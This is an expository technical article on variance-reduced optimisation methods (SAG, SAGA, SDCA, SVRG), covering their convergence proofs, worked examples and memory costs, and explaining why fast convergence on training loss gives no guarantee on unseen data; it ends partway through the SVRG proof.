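# Fast optimisers for finite sums (SAG, SVRG, SDCA) and what they guarantee on unseen data

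## Training loss, test loss and gradient descent

Finite-sum optimisation methods minimise an average of many functions. In machine learning, the average usually runs over a set of training examples, and each function measures how badly a model predicts one of them. The best-known methods are SAG (stochastic average gradient), SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) and SDCA (stochastic dual coordinate ascent). On suitable convex problems, they shrink the error on the training data by a constant factor with each pass over the data, although a typical step uses only one example. These speed guarantees cover only the training data, but people who use a trained model care about its errors on data it was not trained on.

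### A learning problem as a finite sum

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes the usual set-up for deciding whether a news story is about politics. Each story becomes a vector x_i with one entry per vocabulary word, and a label y_i equal to 1 or −1. In RCV1, a standard collection of news stories, the vocabulary has 47,152 words, while a story typically contains fewer than 1,000. A linear classifier with parameters w predicts that y_i is the sign of x_iᵀw.

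The natural aim is to make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes jumps as w moves, and minimising it directly is a hard combinatorial problem. Logistic regression replaces the count with a smooth loss. With l2 regularisation, the loss on example i is

f_i(w) = log(1 + exp(−y_i x_iᵀw)) + (lambda/2)‖w‖².

The logarithm is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows roughly in proportion to its confidence when it is wrong. The regulariser, (lambda/2)‖w‖², discourages large weights. Practitioners usually try several values of lambda and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

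The training risk is the average of these losses over the n training examples:

R_n(w) = (1/n) Σ f_i(w).

This is a finite sum, and the parameters w_ERM that minimise it are called the empirical risk minimiser, or ERM. The population risk R(w) is the expected loss of w on a new example from the distribution that produced the data. The parameters w* minimise R, and the excess risk of any other w is R(w) − R(w*). Since f_i includes the regulariser, R includes it too, so the plain logistic loss on new stories is R(w) − (lambda/2)‖w‖².

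A low training risk by itself proves little about performance on new stories. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a predictor that makes no training mistakes because it stores every training story with its label, but guesses on everything else. A linear classifier is less flexible, but it can often fit every training label when the vocabulary has more words than there are training stories.

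### Smoothness, strong convexity and the condition number

How fast an algorithm can minimise R_n depends on the shape of the function, and two constants summarise that shape. A function f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ L‖v − w‖. It is mu-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a quadratic:

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w) + (mu/2)‖v − w‖².

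For a twice-differentiable function, the two conditions together mean that the curvature in every direction lies between mu and L. Strong convexity also guarantees a single minimiser.

In logistic regression, the logarithmic part of f_i has curvature between 0 and ‖x_i‖²/4, and the regulariser adds exactly lambda in every direction. So L is lambda plus a quarter of the largest ‖x_i‖², and mu is at least lambda. Adding this regulariser makes any convex loss strongly convex, but it also changes the problem a little.

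The ratio kappa = L/mu is the condition number. When kappa is large, the graph of the function resembles a long valley with steep sides, so a step short enough to be safe on the sides makes little progress along the floor.

*A Stochastic Gradient Method with an Exponential Convergence Rate* (Le Roux, Schmidt and Bach, 2013), which introduced SAG, illustrates its rates with n = 100,000, L = 100 and mu = 0.01, so kappa is 10,000. Logistic regression has these constants when lambda = 0.01 and the feature vectors have length up to about 20. These values are the running example from here on.

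### Full gradient descent

Gradient descent repeats the step

w_{k+1} = w_k − eta ∇R_n(w_k),

where eta is the step size. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, gives a two-line proof of its speed. With eta = 1/L, smoothness ensures that one step lowers R_n by at least ‖∇R_n(w_k)‖²/(2L). Strong convexity ensures that the gradient is large wherever there is still far to fall: ‖∇R_n(w)‖² ≥ 2 mu (R_n(w) − R_n(w_ERM)). Putting the second inequality into the first gives

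R_n(w_{k+1}) − R_n(w_ERM) ≤ (1 − 1/kappa) (R_n(w_k) − R_n(w_ERM)).

The difference R_n(w_k) − R_n(w_ERM) is the optimisation error, and it shrinks by a constant factor per step. This is linear convergence, also called geometric or exponential convergence. Cutting the error to a fraction eps of its starting value takes about kappa log(1/eps) steps.

However, each step takes a lot of computation, because evaluating ∇R_n requires n single-example gradients, or one pass over the data. For the running example, Le Roux and colleagues use a sharper form of the bound, which applies to a step almost twice as long, 2/(L + mu), and get a factor of 0.9996 per step. At that rate, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes roughly 5,800 passes, or 580 million single-example gradients. As they acknowledge, the comparison may understate the speed of gradient descent, because L = 100 bounds the curvature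 of the individual losses, and their average can be much smoother.

### Stochastic gradient descent and its noise floor

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example i_k at random and steps along its gradient alone:

w_{k+1} = w_k − eta ∇f_{i_k}(w_k).

A step now requires one gradient, whatever n is. The direction is right on average, because the mean of ∇f_i(w) over all i is ∇R_n(w), but it is wrong on almost every draw, even at the minimiser w_ERM. Although the n gradients sum to zero there, they are not individually zero, because a larger weight on "minister" would fit some stories better and a smaller one would fit others better. SGD started at w_ERM therefore moves away on its first step.

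Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves a recursion that makes the effect precise. Let e_k be the expected squared distance from w_k to the minimiser, and let c bound the variance of the single-example gradients. For eta ≤ 1/L,

e_{k+1} ≤ (1 − eta mu) e_k + c eta².

The factor (1 − eta mu) reflects the progress that gradient descent would make, and c eta² is the noise added at each step. With a constant step size, the two balance when e = c eta/mu. The bound falls geometrically towards that level but guarantees no progress below it.

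An upper bound that stalls does not prove that the algorithm stalls, but one of Weissmann's examples proves it with an exact formula for the error. Let f_i(w) = ½‖w − z_i‖², so that the minimiser is the mean of the data points z_i, and let sigma² be their variance. The error e_k then satisfies e_{k+1} = (1 − eta)² e_k + eta² sigma² and converges to a floor of eta sigma²/(2 − eta). With eta = 0.1, the floor is about 0.053 sigma², and each step removes 19 per cent of the gap between the error and the floor. With eta = 0.01, the floor is about ten times lower, at 0.005 sigma², but each step removes only 2 per cent of the gap. The floor disappears only in special cases, such as when one w minimises every f_i.

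The standard remedy is to shrink the step during the run. Weissmann shows that with the schedule eta_k = 2/(mu(k + 2 kappa)), the expected squared distance falls in proportion to 1/(k + 2 kappa). In the running example, the step starts at 1/L and has halved after 20,000 iterations, a fifth of a pass. Shrinking the step makes the noise die away, but it also reduces the progress per step, so convergence is no longer geometric.

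Kakade's lecture slides, *Optimization in the “Big Data” Regime 3*, give the number of single-example gradients needed as about n kappa log(1/eps) for gradient descent and kappa/eps for SGD. The counts below are in passes for the running example. They drop constants and take both the initial error and the noise to be of order one.

| Target training error | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,000 | 1 |
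| 0.001 | 69,000 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 138,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 207,000 | 100 million |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, and the gradient descent column uses the cruder factor 1 − 1/kappa, which makes the method look about four times too slow. The overall pattern is still robust, with SGD by far the fastest at low accuracy but impractically slow at high accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues point out that, in general, no algorithm can beat the 1/k rate using only unbiased estimates of the gradient. A finite sum provides more information because an algorithm can revisit the same n functions. SAG uses this by storing the latest gradient computed for each example, and so recovers linear convergence while computing only one new gradient per step.

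### Why one pass of SGD has a guarantee on new data

So far the target has been the training risk, but SGD minimises the population risk directly in one case, when it goes through the examples in order and uses each only once. The parameters w_k then depend only on the first k examples, so example k + 1 is equivalent to unseen data. The expected gradient on that example, given w_k, is therefore ∇R(w_k), the gradient of the population risk. Every convergence theorem for SGD then applies with R in place of R_n.

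Chewi carries this out for stochastic convex optimisation, where losses are convex with slope at most G, parameters lie in a ball of radius B, and examples are drawn independently. With a suitable step size, the average of the SGD iterates after one pass has expected excess risk of order GB/√n. If the losses are also mu-strongly convex, the order improves to G²/(mu n). Neither bound includes the number of parameters. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) reaches a single-pass guarantee the same way, by substituting the population risk into a classical convergence theorem of Nemirovski and Yudin. The argument does not use the training loss, so it does not need to compare training loss with test loss.

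It also fails at the first repeated example. By the second pass, w_k already depends on the next story because an earlier step used that story to update the parameters. Given w_k, the expected gradient on that story no longer equals ∇R(w_k). If the algorithm draws its examples at random from the training set, the gradient is still an unbiased estimate of ∇R_n(w_k), so the theorems about training risk still hold, but those about population risk do not.

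A second pass can do real harm in the worst case, so the restriction to one pass is not just a defect of the proof. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that with the step size of order 1/√n that is optimal for one pass, the excess risk after two passes can be as high as a constant that does not shrink with n. The result holds whether the algorithm reshuffles the data between passes, keeps one fixed order or samples with replacement. An ordinary logistic regression may behave far better than this worst case, but the result rules out any general theorem that extends the one-pass guarantee to a second pass at that step size.

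SAG, SVRG and SDCA work on a fixed training set and are fast because they return to the same examples many times. Le Roux and colleagues say that a linear convergence rate on the training cost does not translate into a similar rate on the testing cost, so a guarantee on new data must be established separately.

### Splitting the excess risk in two

The usual route starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Let w_out be the output of any training algorithm. Adding and subtracting training risks gives

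R(w_out) − R(w*) = [R(w_out) − R_n(w_out)] + [R_n(w_out) − R_n(w*)] + [R_n(w*) − R(w*)].

Now take expectations over the training sample and the algorithm's random choices. The last bracket vanishes: w* is a fixed point that does not depend on the sample, so its average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its population risk. What remains is the identity that Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, use:

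E[R(w_out) − R(w*)] = E[R(w_out) − R_n(w_out)] + E[R_n(w_out) − R_n(w*)].

The quantity R(w_out) − R_n(w_out) is the generalisation gap, the amount by which the training risk flatters the output. Lei and colleagues call R_n(w_out) − R_n(w*) the optimisation error, but it measures the output against w*, and it can be negative, since an output tuned to the sample often fits the sample better than w* does. Optimisation theorems measure against w_ERM instead. As R_n(w_ERM) can never exceed R_n(w*), switching to w_ERM turns the identity into an inequality, the form that appears in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018):

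expected excess risk ≤ expected generalisation gap + expected optimisation error.

In the mean-estimation problem, let sigma² now be the variance of the distribution, and suppose the algorithm returns the sample mean exactly, so that the optimisation error is zero. The expected generalisation gap is then sigma²/n, while the expected excess risk is sigma²/(2n), so the bound is loose by a factor of two. On average, the sample mean's training loss is lower than that of w* by the remaining sigma²/(2n). All of the excess risk comes from having a finite sample, so more computation cannot reduce it.

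On a strongly convex finite sum, a method such as SAG multiplies the optimisation error by a constant factor below one with each pass. Its parameters converge to w_ERM, so its generalisation gap approaches that of w_ERM. The convergence proof does not bound the generalisation gap, either during training or at w_ERM.

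## Convergence proofs for SAG, SAGA and SDCA

Gower, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-Reduced Methods for Machine Learning*, describe an idealised way to remove the noise floor of SGD, which is to step along ∇f_i(w_k) − ∇f_i(w_ERM) instead of ∇f_i(w_k). This direction still equals the full gradient on average, because the subtracted gradients average to zero, and it vanishes at the minimiser. The gradients at w_ERM are unknown until the problem is solved, but an algorithm can store an estimate for each example and improve it as it runs. SAG, SAGA and SDCA all do this, so they need memory that grows with n.

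### The SAG step

SAG keeps a table with one entry g_i per example, holding the gradient of f_i at the last parameters where the algorithm evaluated it. Each step draws one example i at random, overwrites g_i with ∇f_i(w_k), and then moves along the average of the whole table:

w_{k+1} = w_k − (eta/n) Σ g_i.

Summing all n entries at every step would be slow. Only one entry changes each time, so the algorithm keeps a running total, subtracting the old entry and adding the new one.

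Three quadratics in one dimension are enough to see the method at work:

f_1(w) = ½(w − 3)², f_2(w) = w², f_3(w) = (3/2)(w − 5)².

The three functions have gradients w − 3, 2w and 3w − 15, so the gradient of their average is 2w − 6 and the minimiser is w = 3. Let w_0 = 0 and eta = 1/4. The table initially holds the gradients at w_0, which are −3, 0 and −15.

- **Step 1.** Whichever function the algorithm draws, it recomputes a gradient that is already in the table. The average is −6, so w_1 = 0 + 6/4 = 1.5, exactly as in gradient descent.
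- **Step 2.** Suppose the draw is f_2. Its gradient at 1.5 is 3, so the table becomes −3, 3, −15, with average −5. Hence w_2 = 1.5 + 5/4 = 2.75.

Gradient descent would have used the true gradient at 1.5, which is −3, and moved only to 2.25. SAG went further because two of its three entries still came from w_0, where the slope was steeper. Here that happened to help, but if the third step draws f_1, the table average is still about −4.1 and w_3 lands at 3.77, well past the minimiser. (The step size in this example is twelve times what the theorem below allows.)

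The table average is also wrong in expectation. Weissmann shows in one line that, given everything up to step k, the expected direction is

(1 − 1/n) × (old table average) + (1/n) ∇R_n(w_k).

In step 2 this is (2/3)(−6) + (1/3)(−3) = −5, whereas the true gradient is −3. With n = 100,000, the current gradient has a weight of only 1/100,000, and the rest of the weight is on old gradients. The direction is therefore biased, so the standard SGD proofs don't apply, since they require directions that equal the true gradient on average.

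The bias is harmless in the long run. If w_k converges, every entry in the table approaches ∇f_i(w_ERM) and the average of the table approaches zero, so the algorithm stops moving even if eta stays fixed. Gower and colleagues define variance reduction by this property, requiring the mean squared difference between the direction and the true gradient to tend to zero. However, the accuracy of the table and the convergence of w_k depend on each other, so a proof has to establish both at once.

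### How fast SAG converges

Le Roux and colleagues proved two results for SAG, with very different step sizes. With eta = 1/(2nL), the expected squared distance to w_ERM is at most a constant times (1 − 1/(8 kappa n))^k. This bound holds for any n and kappa, but it shrinks slowly. Each pass multiplies it by about 1 − 1/(8 kappa), so SAG needs about as many passes as gradient descent, or somewhat more.

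Their other result requires n to be at least 8 kappa. The step size can then be 1/(2 n mu), which is kappa times the previous one, and the expected optimisation error is at most a constant times (1 − 1/(8n))^k. This bound assumes that SAG starts from the average of the iterates from one pass of SGD. Each pass of SAG then multiplies the bound by about exp(−1/8) = 0.8825, which depends on neither n nor kappa. The running example meets the condition, since n = 100,000 and 8 kappa = 80,000, and its step size rises from 0.00000005 to 0.0005.

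For logistic regression, the condition requires lambda to be at least about 2/n times the largest ‖x_i‖². Le Roux and colleagues argue that this usually holds when there are many features, because the theoretically recommended lambda then shrinks more slowly than 1/n. With few features, the best lambda may be of order 1/n, and the condition can fail.

Schmidt, Le Roux and Bach (2015), in *Minimizing Finite Sums with the Stochastic Average Gradient*, removed the condition. With eta = 1/(16L), they prove that

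E[R_n(w_k) − R_n(w_ERM)] ≤ C_0 (1 − min{1/(16 kappa), 1/(8n)})^k.

The constant C_0 combines the initial error, the initial distance to w_ERM and, if the table starts at zero, the size of the individual gradients at w_ERM. When n is at least 2 kappa, the factor per pass is again 0.8825. When n is smaller, each SAG step is guaranteed to reduce the error by the same factor as a step of gradient descent with step size 1/(16L), but computes only one gradient instead of n. The step size depends only on L, so the user does not need to know mu, and the algorithm automatically converges faster if the function curves more strongly near the minimiser.

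The table gives the proved convergence factors per pass for n = 100,000 and L = 100. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent adds an extrapolation from earlier iterates to each full-gradient step.

| Method | mu = 0.01 (kappa = 10,000) | mu = 0.0001 (kappa = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 2/(L + mu) | 0.9996 | 0.999996 |
| Accelerated gradient descent | 0.9900 | 0.9990 |
| SAG | 0.8825 | 0.9938 |

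For mu = 0.01, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 5,800 passes with gradient descent, 230 with its accelerated version and 18 with SAG. The earlier caveat about L also applies here.

SAG's advantage over SGD depends on the accuracy required. If C_0 is about one, the SAG bound guarantees an error of 0.1 after 18 passes, 0.001 after 55 and 0.000001 after 111. The rough counts for SGD at the same errors were 1, 100 and 100,000 passes. The counts are equal at an error of about 0.002, and below that SAG soon needs far fewer passes.

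The long steps require choosing examples in random order. IAG (incremental aggregated gradient), a method from 2007, uses the same table but cycles through the examples in a fixed order. Schmidt and colleagues observed that it can diverge with eta = 1/(16L) and needs a step size of roughly 1/(nL).

### Why the SAG proof is hard

These proofs use a Lyapunov function, which maps the whole state of the algorithm (here w_k and all n table entries) to a non-negative number. If this number is always at least as large as the error and shrinks by a constant factor in expectation at each step, the expected error converges linearly to zero. Finding a suitable function is difficult. The one for SAG is so complicated that Schmidt and colleagues used a computer to verify that certain polynomials in the proof never become negative.

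A much shorter argument came only in 2026, in Zhu, Heath and Mitra's *A Short and Unified Convergence Analysis of the SAG, SAGA, and IAG*. It starts by bounding the age of the table entries. An entry stays unchanged for tau steps only if the algorithm goes tau steps without drawing that example, which is very unlikely once tau is several times n. Over a run of K steps, with probability at least 1 − delta, no entry is ever older than about (8n/3) log(nK/delta) steps. For 100 passes of the running example and delta = 0.01, this is about 86 passes. The bound is very cautious, since a typical entry is only about one pass old, but it holds for all entries at once.

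Because the losses are smooth, an old gradient differs from the current one by at most L times the distance w has moved since, which is at most the total length of the recent steps. SAG is therefore gradient descent with an error that shrinks as the steps do. Zhu and colleagues add the recent steps to the Lyapunov function and show that the resulting function decreases. Their bounds hold with high probability over the random draws, whereas earlier bounds for SAG and SAGA held only in expectation.

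The same argument covers IAG, where no entry is older than one cycle. It gives an error bound of order exp(−k/(kappa n)) after k steps, so one pass of IAG reduces the error about as much as one step of gradient descent. The best previous bound was of order exp(−k/(kappa² n²)).

### SAGA: removing the bias

Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014), in *SAGA*, changed one term of the update. Let g_i now stand for the table entries before the overwrite, and let j be the example drawn. The two methods are then

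SAG: w_{k+1} = w_k − eta [(∇f_j(w_k) − g_j)/n + (1/n) Σ g_i],

SAGA: w_{k+1} = w_k − eta [∇f_j(w_k) − g_j + (1/n) Σ g_i].

SAGA does not divide the correction ∇f_j(w_k) − g_j by n. Averaged over the random choice of j, the term −g_j then cancels the table average, leaving ∇R_n(w_k), so the SAGA direction is unbiased. The larger correction also makes its variance n² times that of the SAG direction for the same table.

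The three quadratics make the trade-off visible. These are the possible directions at w_1 = 1.5, where the true gradient is −3 and the table still holds the gradients at w_0:

| Method | Draw f_1 | Draw f_2 | Draw f_3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −1.5 | 3 | −10.5 | −3 |
| SAG | −5.5 | −5 | −4.5 | −5 |
| SAGA | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |

The SGD directions average to the true gradient, but one of the three points the wrong way. The SAG directions lie close together around the wrong value. The SAGA directions also average to the true gradient, and their spread is three times that of SAG but much smaller than that of SGD.

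Without the bias, a fairly simple Lyapunov function is enough. Let v_i be the parameters at which the algorithm computed g_i, and define

T_k = (1/n) Σ [f_i(v_i) − f_i(w_ERM) − ∇f_i(w_ERM)ᵀ(v_i − w_ERM)] + c‖w_k − w_ERM‖².

Each bracket is the height of f_i at v_i above its tangent at w_ERM. Convexity makes it non-negative, and it is zero when v_i = w_ERM. The sum measures how outdated the table is, and the last term measures how far the parameters are from w_ERM. The constant c sets their relative weight.

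In one step, the two parts change as follows.

1. Each v_i has a chance of 1/n of becoming w_k. The table part therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of its old value, on average, and gains (1/n)(R_n(w_k) − R_n(w_ERM)).
2. Expanding ‖w_{k+1} − w_ERM‖² gives a cross term whose expectation is −2 eta ∇R_n(w_k)ᵀ(w_k − w_ERM), because the direction is unbiased. By strong convexity, this term pulls w towards w_ERM.
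3. The expansion also produces a noise term, eta² times the expected squared length of the direction. Smoothness bounds it by a multiple of the table part plus a multiple of the current error.

So an outdated table adds noise to the parameters, and an error in the parameters enters the table. With eta = 1/(2(mu n + L)) and a suitable c, the shrinkage in each part more than covers what it receives from the other, and

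E[T_{k+1}] ≤ (1 − 1/(2(n + kappa))) T_k.

For SAG, the cross term in item 2 would contain mostly old gradients, and nothing guarantees that these point towards w_ERM.

In the running example, the SAGA factor is about 0.635 per pass, so each decimal digit of accuracy takes about five passes. The theorem requires every f_i to be mu-strongly convex, which holds for regularised logistic regression. If only the average is strongly convex, the 2 in the rate becomes 6. A step size of 1/(3L), which does not depend on mu, also works and gives a factor of about 0.78 per pass. Defazio and colleagues extend the proof to regularisers with corners, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights, for which SAG had no theory.

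### SDCA: working on the dual problem

SDCA reaches a similar rate by a different route. It applies to linear predictors with l2 regularisation, where

R_n(w) = (1/n) Σ l_i(x_iᵀw) + (lambda/2)‖w‖²

and each l_i is a convex function of a single number, the score x_iᵀw. Practitioners had long used coordinate ascent on the dual of this problem to train support vector machines. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent Methods for Regularized Loss Minimization*, supplied a satisfactory analysis for the version that picks coordinates at random.

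The dual comes from replacing each loss with a straight line below it. For any slope −alpha_i, the highest such line is −alpha_i z − l_i*(−alpha_i), where l_i*(u) = max_z (uz − l_i(z)) is the convex conjugate of l_i. After this replacement, the objective is a simple quadratic in w, with its minimum at

w(alpha) = (1/(lambda n)) Σ alpha_i x_i.

The minimum value is the dual objective:

D(alpha) = −(1/n) Σ l_i*(−alpha_i) − (lambda/2)‖w(alpha)‖².

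Since the lines lie below the losses, D(alpha) is at most R_n(w) for every alpha and w. At the alpha that maximises D, D(alpha) equals the minimum of R_n, and w(alpha) is w_ERM. SDCA searches for this alpha by repeatedly picking one example at random and maximising D over its alpha_i alone.

For the squared loss l_i(z) = (z − y_i)², the conjugate is l_i*(−a) = −a y_i + a²/4. Changing alpha_i by d changes w by d x_i/(lambda n). The part of nD that depends on d is

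(alpha_i + d) y_i − (alpha_i + d)²/4 − d x_iᵀw − d²‖x_i‖²/(2 lambda n).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the step:

d = (y_i − x_iᵀw − alpha_i/2) / (1/2 + ‖x_i‖²/(lambda n)).

There is no step size to choose. The numerator is zero when alpha_i equals 2(y_i − x_iᵀw), which is minus the slope of the loss at the current score. So alpha_i is also a stored gradient, reduced to one number. Defazio and colleagues rewrite SDCA with a table of gradients, in which w is always −1/(lambda n) times the sum of the table. This relation has to hold at w_ERM anyway, because the gradient of the regulariser must balance the average gradient of the losses there. *Stochastic Quasi-Gradient Methods* (2018) explains the lack of a noise floor by noting that the coordinates of the dual gradient tend to zero at the solution, so SDCA reduces variance by design.

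The difference R_n(w(alpha)) − D(alpha) is the duality gap. Because D(alpha) is at most R_n(w_ERM), the gap is at least as large as the optimisation error, and we can compute it in one pass without knowing w_ERM. An example with two data points, x_1 = x_2 = 1, y_1 = 1, y_2 = 3 and lambda = 1, illustrates the gap. The lowest training risk is 7/3, at w = 4/3.

| State | w | Training risk | Dual value | Duality gap | Actual error |
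|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, alpha = (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.667 |
| After a step on example 2 | 1.5 | 2.375 | 2.25 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| After a step on example 1 | 1.25 | 2.344 | 2.313 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

The duality gap is never smaller than the error, and here it is two to three times as large. A user can therefore run SDCA until the gap falls below a chosen tolerance, a stopping rule that SGD lacks. For SAG, Le Roux and colleagues suggest monitoring the length of the average of the gradients in the table. This average approximates the full gradient near the solution, but it gives no guarantee while the table is out of date.

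The gap also drives the proof. Suppose that the derivative of each l_i changes by at most 1/gamma times the change in the score, and that ‖x_i‖ ≤ 1. A full maximisation over alpha_i does at least as well as moving it part of the way towards minus the current slope of the loss. For the right fraction, the expected gain in D is at least the duality gap divided by n + 1/(lambda gamma). The gap is at least as large as the distance from D to its maximum, so that distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(n + 1/(lambda gamma)) per step. To bring the expected gap below eps, it is enough to take

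(n + 1/(lambda gamma)) log((n + 1/(lambda gamma))/eps)

steps. The logistic loss has gamma = 4. The squared loss above has second derivative 2 and therefore gamma = 1/2, although Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang list it with gamma = 1.

After rescaling for feature vectors of length 20, the term 1/(lambda gamma) in the running example equals 10,000, the same as kappa. Each pass then multiplies the dual error by about 0.40. Defazio's thesis, *New Optimisation Methods for Machine Learning* (2015), reports that SAGA's proved rate is twice as fast as SAG's and half as fast as SDCA's. These ratios partly reflect how tight each proof is. SAGA and SDCA performed similarly in experiments by Defazio and colleagues.

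Unlike SAG and SAGA, SDCA needs a strongly convex regulariser and the conjugate of each loss. For the logistic loss, the coordinate step has no closed form, so Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang start from an approximate formula and refine the result with a few Newton iterations. SDCA does work for losses with corners, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, but the general guarantee is then of order n + 1/(lambda eps) steps, up to logarithms, and convergence may not be linear.

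### Memory

In general, SAG and SAGA store a table of n gradients, each as long as w. The version of RCV1 that Le Roux and colleagues used has 20,242 stories and 47,236 features, so a full table would contain 956 million numbers, or about 7.6 gigabytes in double precision.

Linear models need almost none of this storage. The gradient of the logistic part of f_i is a single number times x_i, and x_i is already in memory as part of the data. Storing that number for each story takes 20,242 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes. The algorithm computes the regulariser's gradient, lambda w, exactly at each step instead of storing it in the table. SDCA by design stores only one number, alpha_i, per example. A classifier with p classes needs p − 1 numbers per example.

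On sparse data such as news stories, a direct implementation would update tens of thousands of weights per step, because each story contains few of the vocabulary words but the table average has non-zero entries for nearly all of them. Schmidt and colleagues postpone the updates to a word's weight until the word next appears. If the word has not occurred for five steps, its total in the table has not changed, so the algorithm can apply the five missed updates in one operation. The regulariser only rescales all the weights, so the algorithm can account for it with a single stored factor.

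Models without this linear structure, such as neural networks, have no such shortcut. Grouping the examples into batches of 100 and storing one gradient per batch makes the table 100 times smaller, but each step then requires computing 100 gradients. SVRG avoids the table by periodically recomputing a full gradient.

### The data are fixed in these theorems

Every expectation in the rates for SAG, SAGA and SDCA is an average over the algorithm's random choice of examples. Le Roux and colleagues state that they treat the data as fixed. The high-probability bounds of Zhu and colleagues likewise concern unlucky draws of indices, not unlucky training sets. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang point out that their proof for the modified SGD they analyse for the first pass needs the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, whereas their proof for SDCA does not.

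The theorems therefore hold for any n functions with the right smoothness and convexity, wherever they come from. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss at a given w does not depend on whether the label is 1 or −1, so replacing every label in the news collection with the result of a coin toss would not change L, mu or kappa. SAG would still have a guaranteed factor of 0.8825 per pass in the running example, even though no classifier can predict the coin tosses for new stories better than chance.

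## The convergence proof for SVRG

SVRG replaces the gradient table of SAG and SAGA with an occasional full gradient, which it uses to correct many stochastic gradient steps. Johnson and Zhang (2013) introduced the method in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, with a proof of linear convergence little more than a page long. The proof uses only the basic inequalities for smooth and convex functions and a standard idea from simulation, without a Lyapunov function.

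### Control variates

Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a random quantity X, and each draw of X comes with a second quantity Y whose mean we already know. Then X − Y + E[Y] has the same mean as X. Its variance, as Weissmann notes in motivating these methods, is

Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

which is smaller than Var(X) if the covariance is more than half of Var(Y). Statisticians call Y a control variate. *Tracking the gradients using the Hessian* (2017) describes most variance-reduced methods in these terms and finds that they differ mainly in their choice of Y.

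In SVRG, X is the gradient ∇f_i(w) of a random example at the current parameters. Y is the gradient of the same example at an earlier point s, called the snapshot. The mean of Y is ∇R_n(s), which takes one pass over the data to compute and can then be reused for many steps.

Two quadratics, adapted from Fareed and Lodhi (2026), in *Variance Reduction Note 5*, show the effect:

f_1(w) = (3/2)w² + 10w, f_2(w) = ½w² − 10w.

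The average of f_1 and f_2 is w², which has gradient 2w and minimiser 0. The individual gradients are 3w + 10 and w − 10. At the snapshot s = 1, these are 13 and −9, with mean 2. At w = 0.75, the gradient of f_1 is 12.25, so the corrected gradient is 12.25 − 13 + 2 = 1.25.

| Parameters | True gradient | SGD direction | Corrected direction, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 2 | 13 or −9 | 2 or 2 |
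| w = 0.75 | 1.5 | 12.25 or −9.25 | 1.25 or 1.75 |
| w = 0 | 0 | 10 or −10 | −1 or 1 |

At w = 0.75, the correction reduces the error of each draw from 10.75 to 0.25. Each function's large gradient term, 10 or −10, is the same at w and at the snapshot s, so it cancels when the correction subtracts the gradient at s. The remaining error is proportional to the difference in curvature between the two functions times the distance from w to s. If both functions had the same curvature, the corrected gradient would be exact everywhere.

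The last row shows why the snapshot needs replacing. Even at the minimiser, the corrected direction is −1 or 1, so the next step moves away from the solution. A snapshot at 0.1 would make the noise at the minimiser ten times smaller.

### The algorithm

SVRG starts from some snapshot s and repeats three operations.

1. Compute the full gradient ∇R_n(s), which takes one pass.
2. Set w_0 = s and take m steps. Each step draws an example i at random, forms d_t = ∇f_i(w_t) − ∇f_i(s) + ∇R_n(s), and moves to w_{t+1} = w_t − eta d_t.
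3. Choose the next snapshot at random from w_0, …, w_{m−1}.

The second operation, the inner loop, evaluates two gradients per step, one at w_t and one at s, so a full round takes n + 2m single-example gradients. Apart from the current parameters, the algorithm stores only s, ∇R_n(s) and the iterate chosen as the next snapshot. This makes SVRG usable for models whose gradients are too large to store for every example. For linear models, Johnson and Zhang avoid recomputing ∇f_i(s) by storing one number per example, as SAG does, which reduces the count to n + m.

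Johnson and Zhang's theorem covers only the random choice in the third operation, although the last iterate should usually be the best. They call the last iterate the natural choice in practice and used it in their experiments.

### The corrected gradient is unbiased, and its size shrinks

The proof assumes that each f_i is convex and L-smooth, but only their average R_n needs to be mu-strongly convex. Let h(w) = R_n(w) − R_n(w_ERM) be the optimisation error at w.

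The direction d_t is unbiased even without these assumptions. Over the random draw of i, ∇f_i(s) has mean ∇R_n(s), so the two correction terms cancel in expectation and d_t has mean ∇R_n(w_t).

The main work is to bound the expected squared length of d_t. For each example, let

phi_i(w) = f_i(w) − f_i(w_ERM) − ∇f_i(w_ERM)ᵀ(w − w_ERM),

the same height above the tangent as in the SAGA proof, which convexity of f_i keeps non-negative. Smoothness means that a gradient step of size 1/L from w lowers phi_i by at least ‖∇phi_i(w)‖²/(2L), by the same inequality as in the analysis of gradient descent. Since phi_i cannot fall below zero, it must have been at least that large to begin with:

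‖∇f_i(w) − ∇f_i(w_ERM)‖² ≤ 2L phi_i(w).

Now average over all n examples. The slopes ∇f_i(w_ERM) average to zero because w_ERM minimises R_n, so the average of phi_i(w) is h(w). Hence

(1/n) Σ ‖∇f_i(w) − ∇f_i(w_ERM)‖² ≤ 2L h(w).

If the training risk at w is close to its minimum, the individual gradients at w must be close to their values at the minimiser.

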